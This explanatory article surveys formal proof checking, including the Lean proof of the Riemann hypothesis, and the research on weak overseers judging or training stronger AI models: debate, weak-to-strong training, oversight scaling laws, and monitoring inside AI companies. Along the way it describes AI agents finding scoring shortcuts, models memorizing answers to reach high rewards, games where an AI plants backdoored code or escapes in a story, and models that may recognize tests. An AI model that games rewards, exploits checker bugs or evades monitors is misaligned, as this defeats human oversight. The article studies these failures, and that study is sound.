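A formal proof doesn't need a debate, because the judge can check every step. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

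Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results by the rules of Lean's logic. This check doesn't require understanding why the author took a step or how the steps fit together. Several independent programs can do the same check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker reached its step limit in 5 of the proof's 175,187 parts, and accepted them once the limit was raised.

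These checks establish that a formal statement follows from certain axioms, but not that it means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such results, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a whole number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

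Nobody can prove that false statement, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept a proof of it. Understanding the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The proof's success is the strongest evidence that the definitions are right.

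Code can also prove a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to confirm because Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained one that experts had examined. It says that if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exception for 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value there and Mathlib assigns it one, since functions in Lean need a value everywhere. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement exactly.

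The axioms need checking too, since an author could add the conclusion as an axiom and prove it in one line. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) compares Lean's type theory with ZFC. Type theory of this kind can express everything in ZFC, and one version of it can be translated back into ZFC with added axioms about inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist.

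Someone who doubts these additional axioms can still accept the Riemann hypothesis, because it is equivalent to the statement that a certain program will never find a counterexample. As with the proof about the two valves, they only have to believe that Lean's logic is consistent.

### Checking a conclusion or certifying a reasoner

A checker that accepts a proof has confirmed one conclusion but hasn't shown that the proof's author is reliable. Some of OpenAI's papers came with proofs that Lean accepted, but a sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers without Lean code. Certifying a reasoner means proving in advance that all its conclusions will be right.

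Breitner, who created con-leche, tried both approaches on proof checkers themselves. In 2026, AI models helped find several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, and people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes his first attempt, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. This would have confirmed individual results without showing that the checker as a whole was reliable. He gave up on it because the extra work made the checker too slow for practical use.

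Con-leche takes the other approach. It comes with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, so its results don't need a new justification each time. But proving that a checker for all of Lean's logic is reliable would also prove that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the logic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This is the Löbian obstacle in a working program, and the proof for con-leche relies on set theory.

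Breitner could certify con-leche because its task, accepting only valid proofs, can be described exactly. The work of an AI system that writes proofs, gives advice and runs experiments can't be. People can still use such a system for mathematics by sending everything it writes through a certified checker. If the system reasons badly, it fails to produce a proof, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one.

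### Disputes over axioms and human judgment

Interactive proofs and debate can make up for enormous differences in computation. The Goodstein sequence that starts from 4 is too long to write out in this universe, but two perfect debaters could show a judge that it reaches 0. Halving the sequence about 403 million times would leave a single step, and the judge would only have to check that step. No term in the sequence has more than about 403 million binary digits.

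Perfect debaters can't settle Goodstein's general theorem this way, because it covers every starting number and no finite run decides it. Alice could prove it from stronger axioms, but a judge who reasons in PA would have to decide whether to accept them. Bob could agree with every step of the proof and dispute only an axiom. If the judge instead asked Bob for a starting number whose sequence never reaches 0 and he couldn't name one, that would show only that he didn't know of any.

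A judge can check a formal step without understanding every term in it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters agree that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, and that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who has never heard of functors can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues also consider arguments that depend on a method of reasoning that people don't know yet. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, and they think this could be impossible.

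Many important questions, such as whether a contract is fair or a research plan is sensible, have no formal statement. For these, the theorems about debate guarantee only that the outcome agrees with human judgment on the small questions at the end, not that this judgment is right. The 2023 paper leaves open how to deal with judges who are wrong about some questions.

Even a few errors by the judge could matter. In the example with ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob might catch a dishonest Alice in only about 5 of 4,700 debates. If the judge got 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of them. Asking several judges each final question would help if they made different mistakes, but not if they made the same one. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

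## 2022–2026: experiments in which weak overseers judge or train strong models

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments with people and language models to test whether a weak overseer can judge well enough to be useful. In some experiments the overseer judges a stronger model's answers, and in others researchers use its judgments to train the stronger model. The overseer and the model differ in ability or information, not in axioms. Results from before 2025 are now of historical interest because the models tested are far behind the current best, but later work still uses the same experimental designs.

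### History: a weak model teaches a strong one (2023)

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people train a model much more capable than they are. They used a small model in place of the people:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
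3. Train a large model, the student, on these labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to do.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

> share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

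The student might do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from its initial training on text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computation in initial training as the smallest.

| Task | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
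| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Weak labels recovered the least on the task in the last row, predicting human preferences. This is the most worrying result because companies train chatbots with models that make these predictions.

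On the language benchmarks, the student did better when the researchers rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, it helped to train a series of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before. This gave only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on preferences.

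The main danger is that the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap on the language benchmarks, but finding that peak requires correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

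A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) fits these results. According to the theorem, a student's gain over its supervisor is roughly the amount by which the two disagree, provided the student starts with a useful internal representation of the task and fits the labels as well as that representation allows. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student differs from it by 0.10, the student's error is about 0.20. Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a gain, since a student that guesses at random also disagrees with its supervisor.

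More labels from the weak supervisor can reduce the student's gains. With unlimited examples, a student that simply fits the labels would copy its supervisor exactly, and the share recovered would be 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which adding examples labeled by the weak model eventually eliminated the gains, even when the student was much larger.

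Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, so they may imitate a human overseer more easily than these students could imitate a small model. The students' initial training also included human work on similar tasks, but a future model will have no such examples for tasks that no human can do.

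### Training with weak supervision since 2025

In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The supervisor had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student about 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97 of it.

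One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines that estimate with the strong model's own probabilities. For example, if the strong model gives answer A a probability of 70%, and the supervisor picks B on a kind of question it gets right 60% of the time, the weight for A is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A is still more likely, at 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%.

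The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those answers, which is help that an overseer of superhuman models would lack. Their situation was similar to that of the logical inductor, which learns whom to trust because it eventually receives the correct answers. The agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues therefore used only the preference task for the main search.

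The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another failed on programming. So far, the 0.97 result comes from only one pair of small models. When the researchers tried the method that weighs labels on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. They suspect that their way of getting judgments from the larger model was too simple.

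Other work from 2026 changes the weak model's role. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns which of the weak model's labels to trust. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticizes the strong model's answers instead of labeling or judging them, and the strong model then revises its answers. The weak model writes new criticism as the strong model's mistakes change during training. A critic can be useful without being able to solve the problem, much as a reader can point out a confusing step in a proof.

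A model trained on weak labels may also be used on questions unlike those it was trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates the accuracy lost because the questions are new from the accuracy lost because the labels were weak. Weak labels lowered accuracy by 1.15 percentage points with simple training, and by between 0.23 and 2.83 points with three other methods. For the best of these methods, much of the remaining loss also occurred with correct labels, so better supervision on the training questions wouldn't have removed it.

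*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied models that learn by trial and error from rewards that are scarce, noisy or only a stand-in for correctness. Some models quickly reached high rewards by memorizing answers that their written reasoning didn't support. First training them on worked-out reasoning fixed this, but more trial and error probably wouldn't have. This supports the idea that weak supervision mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

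### History: weak models judge strong ones (2024)

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with language models in every role. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. On three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. On the others, debaters and judges had the same information, so any gap between them came from ability.

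The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. They made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also had the judge answer alone.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who always sides with the consultant is correct only half the time. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone, though not more accurate than judges who could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

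The researchers then let the strong model choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only from a consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. Training a model on such judgments could therefore strengthen its mistakes. With an opposing debater, the judge did slightly worse when the model had chosen correctly and much better when it hadn't.

Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate. This is consistent with the theory of debate, in which debaters with more computation can settle harder questions with the same judge. By contrast, an earlier study by Khan and colleagues found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate.

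The theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge decides one small question at the end. Kenton and colleagues prompted their debaters instead of training them to win, and their judges had to evaluate a whole exchange of arguments. So their results don't confirm or contradict the theorems, even though debate succeeded on some tasks and had only a small advantage on many.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI systems are usually in the position of the judge in a consultancy. One model gives them an answer and they decide whether to accept it, a situation the theorems about debate don't cover.

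### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

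> 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins one time in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game, so its rating in the game stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays perfectly, then goes flat again.

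For example, suppose a model's game rating starts to rise from 800 when its general rating is 1,000, gains half a point for each general point, and stops rising when its general rating is 1,300. Its game rating would be 900 at a general rating of 1,200 and would stay at 950 from 1,300 onward.

A counting game showed all three parts. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and then 16. Once a model has found this strategy, more ability can't improve its play.

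The four oversight games gave different curves. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance of success when the overseen model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimate allows for intermediate overseers where they help.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify the one hidden enemy among them | Helps both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
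| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | Helps both sides, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Debate looks far safer than the other games, but a player who moves at random in those games almost never wins.

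The results for code are less alarming than they look in the table. More capable models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect than those from less capable ones.

All these numbers come from simplified games. The researchers told the models to act as opponents, and a model with its own reasons to resist oversight may behave differently. Many of the flaws in the code would have been obvious to a person, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out.

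### Chains of overseers

If a gap in strength is too large for one overseer, several might each cover part of it. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues calculate when this helps by multiplying the chances of success at each step, since every step has to succeed.

Take the simple case in which each point of general ability adds one point to the rating in both roles. Let *d* be the total gap and *a* the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent. With *n* equal steps, the chance that all succeed is

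> [1 / (1 + 10^((*d*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*.

With a gap of 500 and an advantage of 200, the results are:

| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best here, but they help only a little. If the overseer has no advantage, a single step is best, succeeding 5% of the time compared with 4% for two steps. Chains help most in games that favor the overseer. With a gap and an advantage of 800 each, one step succeeds 50% of the time and five steps succeed 88%.

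Burns and colleagues tried a version of this idea in chess, using small steps, and their mixed results on other tasks also suggest that it doesn't always help.

The theory of trust between formal reasoners also has chains, but they fail for a different reason. A parent on the soundness tower can be certain of its successor only if the successor has weaker axioms, so the chain eventually ends. In the model of Engels and colleagues, each successor is more capable and the chain can continue indefinitely, but each step may fail. With a 1% chance of permanent failure at each step, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 69 steps.

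The calculation also assumes the steps are independent. If one overseer misses a problem and passes it on to the next, the formula may understate the chance that later steps fail.

### People who trust the model too much

The overseer models in these experiments stand in for people, who have their own weaknesses, such as confirmation bias (the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes). Someone who knows that a model is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it.

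In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions that were hard for non-experts. A version of GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk with the model, and half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but had no clear benefit overall. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of 1 percentage point on the questions it got right would cancel a gain of 3 points on those it got wrong.

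In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online. Half also received advice from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

These results were less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

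This strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and a person is certain of the answers to 20% of them, which are no easier for the model than the rest. Using the person's answers for that 20% and the model's for the others gives an accuracy of 20% + 0.75 × 80% = 80%. The pair is more accurate than the model alone, even if the person can't recognize any bad arguments. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

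### When the answer key is wrong

An overseer's mistakes can also distort a stronger model's measured performance. If 10% of an answer key is wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 90%, while one that matches the key, mistakes included, scores 100%.

This could reverse the result of a weak-to-strong experiment. In the earlier example, the supervisor had 60% accuracy, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, and on those questions the supervisor makes the same mistakes while the other two models answer correctly. The supervisor's score rises to 70%, the student's falls to 65% and the ceiling falls to 80%. The share recovered is now −0.5, so the student seems worse than the supervisor even though it is more accurate.

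On a 50-problem test, each error in the answer key can change a model's score by 2 percentage points. When a strong model disagrees with the key, someone has to check the model's answer before counting it as a mistake.

Sometimes no single person can supply the key. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that cross several specialties. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. For a question with *K* options, each belonging to a different specialty, the method works as follows:

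1. Pick one option at random and ask its specialist whether it is the answer.
2. If the specialist says no, record whether the model picked that option.
3. Calculate *q*, the share of these cases in which the model avoided the rejected option.
4. Estimate the model's accuracy as (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose a question has four options, and a specialist has rejected one of the three wrong ones. The model avoids the rejected option 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options. Only a third of its mistakes then land on the rejected option, so choosing that option 10% of the time implies that the model is wrong 30% of the time and right 70% of the time. The formula gives the same accuracy, 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

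Rejecting an option gives less information than identifying the correct one. If a model is 70% accurate on four-option questions, estimating its accuracy as precisely as 100 correct answers would allow takes about 386 rejections. The method also magnifies specialists' errors. If 1% of the rejected options are correct, a perfect model appears to be 97% accurate.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions and used its estimates to improve AI systems. The method makes up for narrow knowledge, but it needs a specialist who can reliably rule out each option, so it can't help with a question that is beyond all the specialists.

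### Adjusting caution to the record

An overseer who can't evaluate a stronger model's plan may still notice that it is unusual. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this to limit what an agent does. The agent gives each possible action a value *U*. Several weaker overseers also score each action, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from the scores they give a safe default, such as doing nothing. Call this total Δ. The system takes the action with the highest value of

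> *U* − *λ*Δ,

where *λ* sets the level of caution. Suppose a plan has a value of 10 and the default has a value of 4. If three overseers' scores for the plan differ from their scores for the default by 1, 0 and 2, then Δ is 3. The system carries out the plan if *λ* is below 2 and otherwise takes the default.

The method adjusts *λ* after each action. If the target is harm in at most 5% of cases, one harmful action raises *λ* by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. The long-run rate of harm therefore can't stay above 5%, even if someone chooses the situations to defeat the system. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that had been set up to cause harm, and harm rates came close to the targets.

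This is one of the few cases in which an experiment closely matches a theorem, but the theorem has strong conditions. It assumes that enough caution prevents harm. This fails if every overseer scores a harmful action the same as the default, because Δ is then 0 and no value of *λ* will stop the action. The theorem also assumes that someone notices harm after it happens, since otherwise *λ* won't rise. Even when these conditions hold, a limit on average harm does not prevent a single irreversible disaster.

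In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied an overseer with very little ability. An agent crossing a grid that contains lava can act alone or ask for help. The overseer doesn't know where the agent is going, and if it steps in, it picks at random among the moves that avoid lava. After both had learned when to involve the overseer, the agent reached its goal without entering the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models of equal size to play these roles in tasks with software tools, and safety violations fell.

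They prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the agent can't gain by acting more independently if doing so hurts the overseer. But the overseer can correct the agent only when the agent asks, so the designer has to make sure these conditions hold.

### Current models as supervisors

*ReplayRCA* (October 2026) tests models as supervisors of AI agents. The supervisor checks an agent at points during a task and can step in. Replaying the task shows how much the intervention changed the outcome, and the score includes a penalty for interruptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved the outcome by 29.1 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, improved it by 27.5, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Three other supervisors, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, were at least 6 points lower, although not all of these differences were statistically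 clear.

The two best supervisors wrote the most at each check, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Spending more computation on each check may make up for a smaller model, but five supervisors are too few to establish this. The experiment didn't use equal numbers of failed and successful runs from each agent, so it doesn't show how well a supervisor can separate good runs from bad ones by the same agent.

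### Oversight inside AI companies

Companies already use AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar oversight protocols in production, as they report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Companies may use these protocols without saying so, but there is no public evidence of how well they work outside experiments.

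The amount of work may be a more immediate problem than its difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. A reviewer who could understand any one change may not have time to read them all. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick some of a company's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on that research would stop until they can.

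Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the company's use of automated monitoring, isolated environments, programs that block certain actions, and reviews of code changes. The report's case for safety starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It lists as limitations that this claim may be wrong and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, the model being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

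METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

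A conclusion that depends on models' limited abilities becomes weaker as the models improve. METR, with much more access to internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

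Outside reviewers can find problems that a company misses in its own argument, but this takes time. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent a combined total of about four months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument assumed that a model would need to be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans.

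The reviewers gave two counterexamples from ordinary software. In 2012, a faulty update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. The normal checks let both changes through, so nobody had to hide anything.
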